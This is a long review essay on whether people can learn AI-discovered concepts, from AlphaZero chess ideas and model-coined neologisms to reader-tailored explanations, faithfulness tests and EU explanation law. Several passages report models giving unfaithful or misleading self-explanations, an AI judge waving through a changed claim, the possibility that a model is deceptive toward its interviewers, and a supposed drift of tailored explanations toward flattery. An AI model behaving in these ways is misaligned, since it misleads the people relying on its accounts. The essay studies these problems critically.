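DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure then explores sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the ideas behind AlphaZero's plans without first deciding what to look for.

They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably depend on something that AlphaZero learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with weaker lines that it had explored. They then looked for a list of numbers *v*, the concept vector, such that

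*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity of one layer of the network in the chosen line and *z*⁻ is its activity in a weaker line. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the program picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to leave most entries at zero, which fits the idea of a concept as a single compact unit of knowledge. The problem is *convex*, which means that a solution with nothing better close by is the best one anywhere. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as published, so the program presumably also demanded some minimum gap between the two sides.)

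Suppose the layer had only two numbers and the minimum gap were 1. At one step the chosen line produces the activity (5, 3) and a weaker line produces (3, 2). At the next step they produce (4, 1) and (3, 1.5). The differences are (2, 1) and (1, −0.5). Two vectors that meet both conditions are (2, 1), with gaps of 5 and 1.5, and (1, 0), with gaps of 2 and 1. The program selects (1, 0) because its total size is 1, while that of (2, 1) is 3. The main layer that Schut and colleagues searched had 16,384 numbers.

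They also tried a version of the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In positions the program had not seen, the conditions held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish.

The search produced far more vectors than anyone could study, so the researchers filtered them. The teachability filter tested whether AlphaZero could teach a concept to an earlier version of itself, using positions that illustrated the concept. The student had to be a version that chose the teacher's move less than 20% of the time in such positions, and this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Students then trained on some of the positions and were tested on others. They improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

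The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1%. But the comparison measures what people play rather than what they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely risk in a game could be counted as new.

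### Four grandmasters

Four chess grandmasters, all of whom had won a world title, tried to learn these concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

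The percentages below come from the 2023 preprint, and the counts come from the journal version by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
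| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, because 7 of 15 is 47%. The preprint's 44% fits 7 of 16, and the journal still gives this grandmaster's gain as 6 points. The discrepancy is only one puzzle, but in a study this small, one puzzle noticeably changes the percentage. The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

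The journal version adds that scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If each of the ten changes had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. That test ignores the size of the changes. Schut and colleagues account for size and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small, because with these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, an ordinary standard error can't be less than about 0.3. An error of 0.3 would still leave the gain statistically significant, though by a much smaller margin, so the grandmasters probably did improve.

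It is less clear that the grandmasters improved by learning the concepts. They were given different puzzles before and after the lesson. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with only four in each set, one set can easily be harder than the other. Neither version of the study describes a control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, though the AI students did have that comparison.

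A control group matters here because the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The journal version acknowledges this possibility but argues that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. This only partly answers the concern, because one of them had matched none of AlphaZero's first 12 moves. A player who learned only that AlphaZero tends to play slow, quiet moves might do better on every concept at once. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the preprint, after the lesson they often named AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

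One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that involves restricting the opponent and exploiting weaknesses. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advance exposed the enemy king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead.

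Teaching seems to have failed for another concept, which involves playing for space while behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle. In a puzzle afterwards, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions for one concept have in common. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both old ideas, but combining them surprised the grandmasters. The study is therefore decent evidence that AlphaZero combines ideas in ways that strong players don't expect and can partly learn. It isn't evidence of concepts that are alien in the strict sense, because the grandmasters could not have learned those. The journal version calls the result a proof of concept, which is about right.

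### The argument for new words

Grandmasters could learn from examples because chess puzzles have clear answers. In most other fields people would have to talk about a new concept, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that they need new words, or neologisms, to do so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently.
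2. Understanding and controlling AI is therefore a problem of communication. People have to refer to machines' concepts and get their own concepts across.
3. Communication works best at a middle level of detail. A list of every number in a network is too fine, and a record of its outputs is too coarse.
4. Familiar words mislead. Researchers once found a "sentiment neuron", a part of a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the network's notion of sentiment is the human one.
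5. A new word is short, can be used again, and combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

They conclude that researchers should coin words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

Hewitt and colleagues assume the first premise without trying to prove it. One of their examples is a surprising move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. They say the concept behind the move remains unknown, but they can only suppose there was one. Their other example is the AlphaZero study. They describe its concepts as alien but learnable and the teaching as successful, which goes further than the study's journal version does.

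The fourth premise is the most persuasive, and it also applies to the familiar medical terms in automatic concept lists. An unfamiliar label would at least lead readers to ask what it means, but they can't learn anything from it until someone has taught them its meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues also answer several rival views, including the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. They reply that tiny, meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's answer for reasons people can't follow, and that systems with superhuman abilities should widen the gap. The second reply assumes that greater ability comes from different concepts, but as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, it may sometimes come from faster calculation with the same ones.

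Pierucci and colleagues describe a dispute over whether capable models come to represent the world in the same way. One group found that the evidence for overall convergence weakened considerably once they corrected for model size, although models still represented the same items as close neighbours. Pierucci and colleagues add that two models could share a distinction that no human understands, so convergence among models would not necessarily bring their concepts closer to people's.

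A second rival view is that existing words are enough, because people can always combine them into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, and object only that long descriptions are cumbersome. This is a large concession, since their paper's title includes the word "can't" and the remaining objection is only about convenience. Convenience matters, because planning a street would be very hard if people had to define "house" in every sentence, but it doesn't show that there is anything ordinary language can't express.

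Other researchers hope for a complete map of a model's circuits, the groups of internal parts that carry out particular steps. Hewitt and colleagues respond that such maps don't scale to large models, and that biologists who mapped every nerve connection in the worm *C. elegans* still don't properly understand how it works. The worm example is a good reason to doubt that a map would be enough, but a weaker reason to prefer new words to maps, because researchers may need a map to find out which things need a name.

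### Asking a model what a word means

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a way to make such words, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it at length in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add one new word, whose embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated existing word's. They show the model questions that end by using the new word to request a kind of answer, paired with answers that have some property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusts only the new embedding, until the model favours those answers over its usual ones. The model therefore behaves as before whenever the new word is absent.

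The researchers then ask the model what the word means. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and see whether the model behaves the same way. They score the result as the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

(result − normal) / (training examples − normal).

A score of 100% matches the examples, and a higher score overshoots them. Most of the results for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, look like this:

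| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The method came from an accidental finding. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a word that produced one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. One was "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That closed about 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma gave little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The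 word also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it reduced the median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, meaning that it affects a model the same way as another word, though the two seem unrelated to people. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, adds that "lack" captured the terse tone of the trained word better than a plain request for a single sentence did, though this is an impression from reading the answers. "Statement" matched the trained word's effect on length better than "lack" did, closing 86% of the gap.

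Not every odd word shortens answers, since "record", which Gemma also gave as a synonym, had no effect. Even so, "lack" may be less strange than it looks. Many people asked for "a lack answer" might guess that something should be missing from it. People are also familiar with the property of being one sentence long. The case shows that a model can connect an ordinary word with an ordinary property in a way people wouldn't predict, but it doesn't show that the model has a concept people don't have.

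The long descriptions need some caution too. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each new word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a single instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the word "like", Gemini based the instruction partly on how often Gemma was using it, not only on what Gemma had written about it. Replacing the new word with a description also tests only whether the two produce the same behaviour, not whether the description is faithful.

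In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the exercise with Mistral 7B, another small model, and got less exotic results. They trained one word for short answers and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. The model gave sensible synonyms such as "brief" and "childlike". It sometimes produced words that don't exist, including "poornessily", but Park and colleagues suspect that these came from the model failing to produce the new word.

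The figures from Park and colleagues also bear on whether existing words are enough. For short answers, an ordinary English instruction closed 94.8% of the gap, against 95.5% for the new word. For answers suited to children, English did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. When they used both new words in one prompt, the score for suitability to children dropped to 23.4%, which counts against the claim that new words combine well, though Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations. The comparison favored English, however, because the researchers chose properties they could already describe and tested the same instructions that had produced the training examples. Nobody could write such an instruction for a concept that people lack.

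Two experiments come closer to a machine's own concept. In the first, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between the answers it scored highest and the rest. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to answers requested as extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as extremely *not* good. One example of a good answer was effusive, and refusals were often among the lowest-scored answers. These examples give a reader a rough idea, in ordinary English, of which answers Gemma scores highly.

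In the second, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time with the new word and 28.1% of the time when it saw five examples instead. People may well lack a concept that matches "probable according to Gemini". But the test measured whether one model could use another model's concept, and nobody tried to teach that concept to a person.

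### Who could learn a new concept

A new word is useful only to someone who can learn what it refers to. Hewitt and colleagues call this condition proximity, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that learners make progress on things they can't yet do alone but can do with help. Proximity depends on the learner, so if AlphaZero's ideas are just beyond a world champion, they may be far beyond a club player. New concepts may therefore reach experts first and lay users last or never.

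There is little direct evidence for this. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn the concepts, but they didn't test anyone else. They suggest that other learners may need a different kind of teaching. The stronger players among the four grandmasters did not gain more, but we can infer little about ordinary players from this because all four were among the best in the world.

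Schut and colleagues used AI students that already played chess, because the game is too complex to learn from a few examples of one concept. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had done only after tens of thousands, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, of further rounds of training. Networks don't learn as people do, but a person probably needs the basics too. Someone who doesn't know why an exposed king is dangerous can copy AlphaZero's bishop move but won't know when to play it again.

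Expertise can also make the concepts harder to learn. The grandmasters had spent years learning to protect the king and not to give pieces away, and AlphaZero's plans often broke those rules. A less experienced player would have fewer habits to overcome. A study that taught the same concepts to grandmasters, club players and beginners, each with a control group, could show whether expertise helps more than it hinders.

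A new concept can also be easy to understand. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on scientific ideas that researchers are unlikely to think of but can understand once somebody states them. If a classifier had discovered a sign of melanoma that was easy to see, such as a difference in colour, a dermatologist could show it to a patient in a minute. If the sign were a subtle combination of features, the dermatologist might learn it from a few hundred sorted photographs. The patient, with only one mole to look at and little time to study, would learn only the sign's name.

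## One explanation reworded for each reader

A patient with one mole can't study hundreds of sorted photographs, but a language model could put the dermatologist's explanation into words the patient already knows. It could do the same for an auditor or an engineer, and then answer their questions. Writing a version for each reader used to take a person's time, but a model can do it in seconds. The harder job now is checking that all the versions still describe the same classifier.

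### Choosing words for a profile

A system that rewords explanations needs some idea of who is reading. The reader can describe themselves, or the system can infer their background from how they respond. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, combine the two in COMPASS, a prototype that explains work plans for teams of robots and people. It works roughly like this:

1. COMPASS looks up the reader's profile: AI expert, domain expert (in finance or administration) or non-expert.
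2. Another program estimates how attentive the reader is and how much they understand. (Vázquez and colleagues assume that such a program is available.)
3. COMPASS fills three gaps in a standard prompt, for the level of detail, the tone and the format.
4. A language model writes the explanation.
5. The reader accepts or rejects it, and COMPASS updates its records for that profile.

To choose an option, COMPASS first estimates the chance that a reader with this profile will accept it:

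*r* = (acceptances + 1) / (acceptances + rejections + 2).

COMPASS then gives the option a value of 5 + 15*κr*^0.88, where *κ* is 1 if the option suits the reader's estimated state of mind, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, so *r* was 77% and the value with a full match was about 17. Further feedback brought the totals to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, which lowered the value to about 11, and COMPASS switched to step-by-step lists. When the same reader came back after a long day, it switched to a few bullet points.

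### A model that teaches

Readers of COMPASS can accept an explanation or reject it, but they can't say what confused them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, instead propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model proactively explains itself in a multi-turn conversation. The model keeps track of what the reader knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the reader understand the model better.

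One of the paper's examples, all of which are hypothetical, is a chess program that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positional play, chooses puzzles to suit that player, and then introduces a new concept under an invented name. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had no such help.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A conversation covers only what comes up in it, so it may miss important behaviour. It also relies on a cooperative model, and they recommend examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high or the model may be deceptive. They do suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, which would make it harder for the model to keep up a false story. The method is difficult to evaluate because the reader's replies are part of it, so no two readers get quite the same explanation.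 A model's picture of its reader may also change its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways.

A further objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to inspect. Kim and colleagues answer that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. The clinic would need something like this, because a patient and a dermatologist who had each talked to the model alone could not otherwise compare what they had learned.

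### What readers gained

Vázquez and colleagues tested whether people could tell whom a text was for. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations, half about a building site and half about a farm, and picked a profile for each. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, when guessing among three profiles would give 33%. The results for individual profiles varied far more:

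| Text written for | Recognised, building site | Recognised, farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Domain experts | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-experts | 36.7% | 23.3% |

These rates average about 45% and 57%, so the overall figures must come from a slightly different calculation. The low scores for non-experts are partly due to the design. The 72 texts covered every combination of profile, detail, tone and format, so some of those for non-experts were long and formal, and people were unlikely to recognise them as meant for non-experts.

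In a second study, 32 people read an explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they would prefer, and received a new version. They rated how appropriate each of the three was in both versions. For the building site, 40 of the 96 ratings rose, 26 stayed the same and 30 fell, even though people had just said what they wanted. The word "detailed" may be part of the problem, since 12 of the 19 AI and domain experts whose first explanation was meant to be detailed described it as a summary.

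In a larger experiment, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*) showed 128 people seven charts and heat maps that explained a model's predictions, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used such charts gained the most.

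Neither rating measures understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of it, and in Nimmo and colleagues' experiment such ratings had almost no relation to test scores. The prompt is another reason for caution, because it included a request for "any relevant accuracy improvements". The text beside a heat map of a circuit board therefore mentioned that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the system even if they can't read the heat map, and this was one of the two scenarios where trust rose most. Everyone read the same text, so the experiment didn't test tailoring.

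Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the XAI Gap*, had a language model write a list of feature weights for experts and a paragraph for everyone else in a single reply. Both explained why a program had linked someone's fitness-tracker data with good or poor well-being. When 56 people compared the paragraph with a LIME chart side by side, they rated its practical quality at 1.00 and the chart's at −0.16, on a scale from −3 to 3. But when each person had seen only one of them, the scores were 0.46 and 0.17, too close to tell apart. The second comparison is more relevant because most readers will see only one version.

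The language model in this system also had to work out the feature weights itself. With no worked examples in its prompt, LLaMA3's ranking of the features had almost no correlation with LIME's (0.01). With a few examples, the correlation was 0.92. Yet the texts written without examples had no grammatical errors, while the others averaged 0.81 each, so readers couldn't tell from the writing that the ranking was close to random. Paraschou and colleagues also compared only the expert list with LIME, and didn't check that the paragraph for non-experts matched the list.

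Some newer studies test readers with questions that have right answers. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) varied the order in which explanations of recommendations presented information. Readers answered 86.5% of questions correctly when the order was based on their own past use of explanations, 73.0% when a language model arranged the information based on a profile, and 64% to 66% with two orders that ignored their history. This is the best evidence here that tailoring can work, though the study measured whether readers took in the information, not whether it was true of the system.

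*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people's decisions on questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, those who also saw an expert's explanation scored 55.5%, and those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%. Even the last group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. The result is more encouraging than those of Palod and colleagues, perhaps because a careful reader can check a logic puzzle more easily than an advanced physics problem.

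*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) bears on whether plain explanations can close the gap between experienced and inexperienced readers. Eighteen computer science students used a tool that explains the inner workings of language models, and their test scores did not correlate significantly with their earlier experience of such models. The paper suggests that the tool reduced barriers to understanding. But the correlation was 0.30, and with so few students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

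### When two versions agree

None of these studies checked whether a patient's version and an expert's version would lead their readers to expect the same behaviour from the model. A simple test is to look for a case where the two versions justify contradictory predictions of what the model will do. The versions are *consistent* if there is no such case.

Suppose the dermatologist reads: "For moles like this one, the classifier outputs 'melanoma' if it detects an atypical pigment network, and 'harmless mole' if it doesn't." A language model offers two versions for the patient:

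- **Version A:** "For moles like yours, the program gives a warning if it finds an irregular mesh of brown lines, and otherwise gives none."
- **Version B:** "For moles like yours, the program gives a warning if the edge is irregular and the colour uneven, and otherwise gives none."

Now imagine editing the photograph in two ways.

| Edited photograph | Dermatologist's text | Version A | Version B |
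|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh removed, edge and colour unchanged | Harmless | Harmless | Melanoma |
| Mesh kept, edge smoothed and colour evened out | Melanoma | Melanoma | Harmless |

Version A passes, but version B fails even though the mole does have an irregular edge and uneven colour and a patient might find version B easier to follow. The patient's and the dermatologist's accounts in the opening example differ in the same way, so they are consistent only if neither reader takes their own account to be the whole reason.

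A single contradictory case shows that two versions are inconsistent, but they could still be inconsistent after passing any number of checks. Version A also passes only if readers apply its words to the same moles, and dermatologists agree only moderately on what counts as an atypical network.

Leaving something out is different from misleading. If the patient's text said only that the program had found an irregular mesh of brown lines, the patient would have no firm basis for predicting what the program would do without the mesh. Version B gives them a wrong prediction. The consistency test doesn't penalize omissions, so even a blank page would pass. Whoever approves the text must also ask whether the missing information would change the reader's decision. A patient can do without the term "pigment network", but if there was ink beside the mole, they need to know that ink can cause false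 alarms.

Readers also fill in gaps, so a patient who hears one reason may assume it is the only one. It would therefore be safer to show both readers some edited photographs, ask each what the classifier will do, and compare their answers.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, uses a stricter standard for rewritten text, which a rewrite fails if it rules out a situation that the source permits. Suppose the dermatologist's text says that the classifier *often* flags moles with this network, and the patient's says that it *always* does. The two don't contradict each other about any single mole, because "often" allows either output. But the patient's version fails because it rules out exceptions that the dermatologist's allows.

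Kaliutau also tested whether AI judges notice such changes. In each of 80 passages, one claim was made stronger or more precise, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". The judges saw the altered sentence first in the original passage and then in a version that a language model had reworded throughout. In a third condition, they also had a checklist telling them to look for changes in certainty, frequency and scope. Every approval in this table is a mistake, because every passage contained an altered claim.

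| Judge | Original passage | Reworded passage | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

In one case DeepSeek approved a passage and described its change from "often" to "always" as "minor". A version for a new reader is always a full rewrite, so the middle column applies to a clinic that lets one model check another's work. The checklist is an easy improvement, but it may also make judges reject good rewrites. Kaliutau didn't test that directly, though GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed.

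### Whether the original was true

Two versions of an explanation can agree and both be wrong about the model. This is a serious risk when the original is a language model's self-explanation, which may not be faithful at all. A *counterfactual test* checks an explanation against the model by changing the input and seeing whether the explanation predicted the new output.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this to 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other AI models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, first without the explanation and then with it. If their accuracy is *a*₀ without it and *a*₁ with it, the score is

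(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. If accuracy rose from 75% to 81%, for example, the score would be 0.06 / 0.25, or 24%.

The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Averages by subject ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

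The paper also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the replacements kept about nine-tenths of the benefit. The paper emphasises this small drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the benefit that remained seems at least as important. Much of what a self-explanation conveys is probably what any capable model would guess, such as that high blood sugar suggests diabetes.

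Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. The outside model predicted just as well as the model itself. This doesn't flatly contradict the other result, because it concerns yes-or-no predictions by two small, specially trained models. When they trained models to write explanations, the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

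They also warn against relying on narrow tests, such as those that plant a hint in a question. They cite *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), in which a training method gained 35 points on tests with hints but only 2 on more general questions.

The predictors in all of these tests were AI models, and the same explanations may help people less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. AI judges gained about 15 to 30 points, though part of that may come from guessing more often. One person read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted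 that it would call police officers' work dangerous.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and finds that their explanations of a single decision often disagreed when the prompt changed. Requests for a patient's version and a dermatologist's version are different prompts, so a model that answers each from scratch may give different reasons as well as different words. It would be safer to write one explanation, test it against edited inputs, and only then reword it for each reader.

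### What readers want to hear

COMPASS chooses the version of an explanation that its readers are most likely to accept. Vázquez and colleagues limit the risk of this by letting it vary only detail, tone and format, but readers' feedback still influences the length, and a shorter version has to leave something out. Suppose 90% of patients accept a version that leaves out the classifier's error rate and 60% accept one that includes it. COMPASS would rate the first version higher, regardless of how it affects patients' decisions.

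None of these studies tested whether tailored explanations drift towards flattery over time, so we don't know how often it happens. But there is a clear incentive, since Palod and colleagues' readers rated one-sided arguments as the most helpful. A conversational model has more opportunity to drift than COMPASS does. If a patient seems frightened of biopsies, the model can slow down and use gentler words, but it can also dwell on the signs that the mole is harmless.

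A designer can guard against this by fixing the reasons before the model knows who will read them, and by scoring each version on something other than approval. The score could measure whether readers correctly predict what the classifier will do, or whether they choose well, as in the earlier payoff example. Some patients will still prefer the version without the error rate, and the clinic will have to give them the version that includes it.

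## Explanations for auditors and for people affected by a decision

The patient and the auditor did not choose the mole classifier. Both depend on what the clinic and the software company disclose, so lawmakers have given each some rights to information. The patient asks about one output and what could change it, while the auditor asks how the classifier behaves across many patients and may have to group them in ways the company never did.

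### One mole and 420 melanomas

In a hypothetical audit, the classifier missed 48 of 420 photographed melanomas. The company groups the misses by camera in its report, while the auditor groups them by skin tone.

| Sorted by | Group | Melanomas | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Clinic camera | 210 | 24 | 11.4% |
| Camera | Phone | 210 | 24 | 11.4% |
| Skin tone | Lighter | 400 | 40 | 10% |
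| Skin tone | Darker | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Both breakdowns are correct, but only the second shows a problem. There were just twenty melanomas on darker skin, so the true miss rate there could plausibly be between about 22% and 61%. Even 22% would be well above the rate on lighter skin.

Reading many of the explanations given to patients would not have revealed the problem either. When the classifier misses a melanoma, the explanation lists reasons the mole looked harmless, and these read just like the reasons given for a harmless mole. Only a biopsy or later follow-up can show which melanomas the classifier missed.

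The auditor's table is no better for the patient. Suppose the classifier labels a mole on darker skin "harmless" and the patient asks why. "It misses 40% of melanomas on skin like yours" is alarming, and the patient could easily misread 40% as the chance that this mole is a melanoma. If the 20 melanomas came from 1,000 moles, and the classifier labelled 808 of those moles harmless, 8 of the 808 were melanomas. The patient's chance is therefore about 1%, compared with 2% before the test.

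Even the corrected figure doesn't explain this particular output. The statement "In better light, the output would have been 'melanoma'" explains it better, and the patient can respond by asking for another photograph. But the auditor learns nothing from it about the other 999 moles.

### Why a formula is not enough

European law has the most developed answer to the affected person's question. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

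A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her as unable to afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, so the explanation she received didn't fit the decision.

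A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should get her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, which is close to what an auditor would ask for.

The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation", but that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

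The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A description of some other procedure would not meet that requirement, however clear it was. If the score CK received did differ from the one that led to the refusal, the company has to explain the difference.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether an explanation was true. The Vienna court asked about this and got only a partial answer. CK can check that her personal data are correct. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. The regulator or court could have the formula tested, but the Court required disclosure so that they could weigh those interests, and it didn't set out a duty to test the explanation.

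Explaining by variation also leaves the company a choice. In an invented scoring rule, applicants get 5 points for each year at their address (up to 25), 20 for a permanent job, and 15 for a record without missed payments. They need 45 points. An applicant with a permanent job, one year at the address and one missed payment has 25. Two explanations are both true:

- "You would have passed with four more years at your address."
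- "You would have passed with one more year at your address and no missed payment."

The first explanation gives the applicant a reason to wait, while the second gives them a reason to check whether they really missed a payment. A company allowed to choose between them can omit the item most open to challenge.

A variation can also help someone contest a decision even if it is useless as advice. The expert's examples of CK's data included her date of birth, address and sex. If CK learned that a different sex would have changed her score, she could complain even though she could not act on the information.

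### The AI Act and its dates

CK's right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. Its Article 86 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*) lets a person ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and only where no other EU law provides the same right.

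Articles 13 and 14 are meant for the people who deploy and oversee high-risk systems, rather than for auditors or people affected by a decision. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers clear instructions that include the system's accuracy and known risks. The Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret and override its output.

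| Provision | Reader | What the reader should get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Affected person | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
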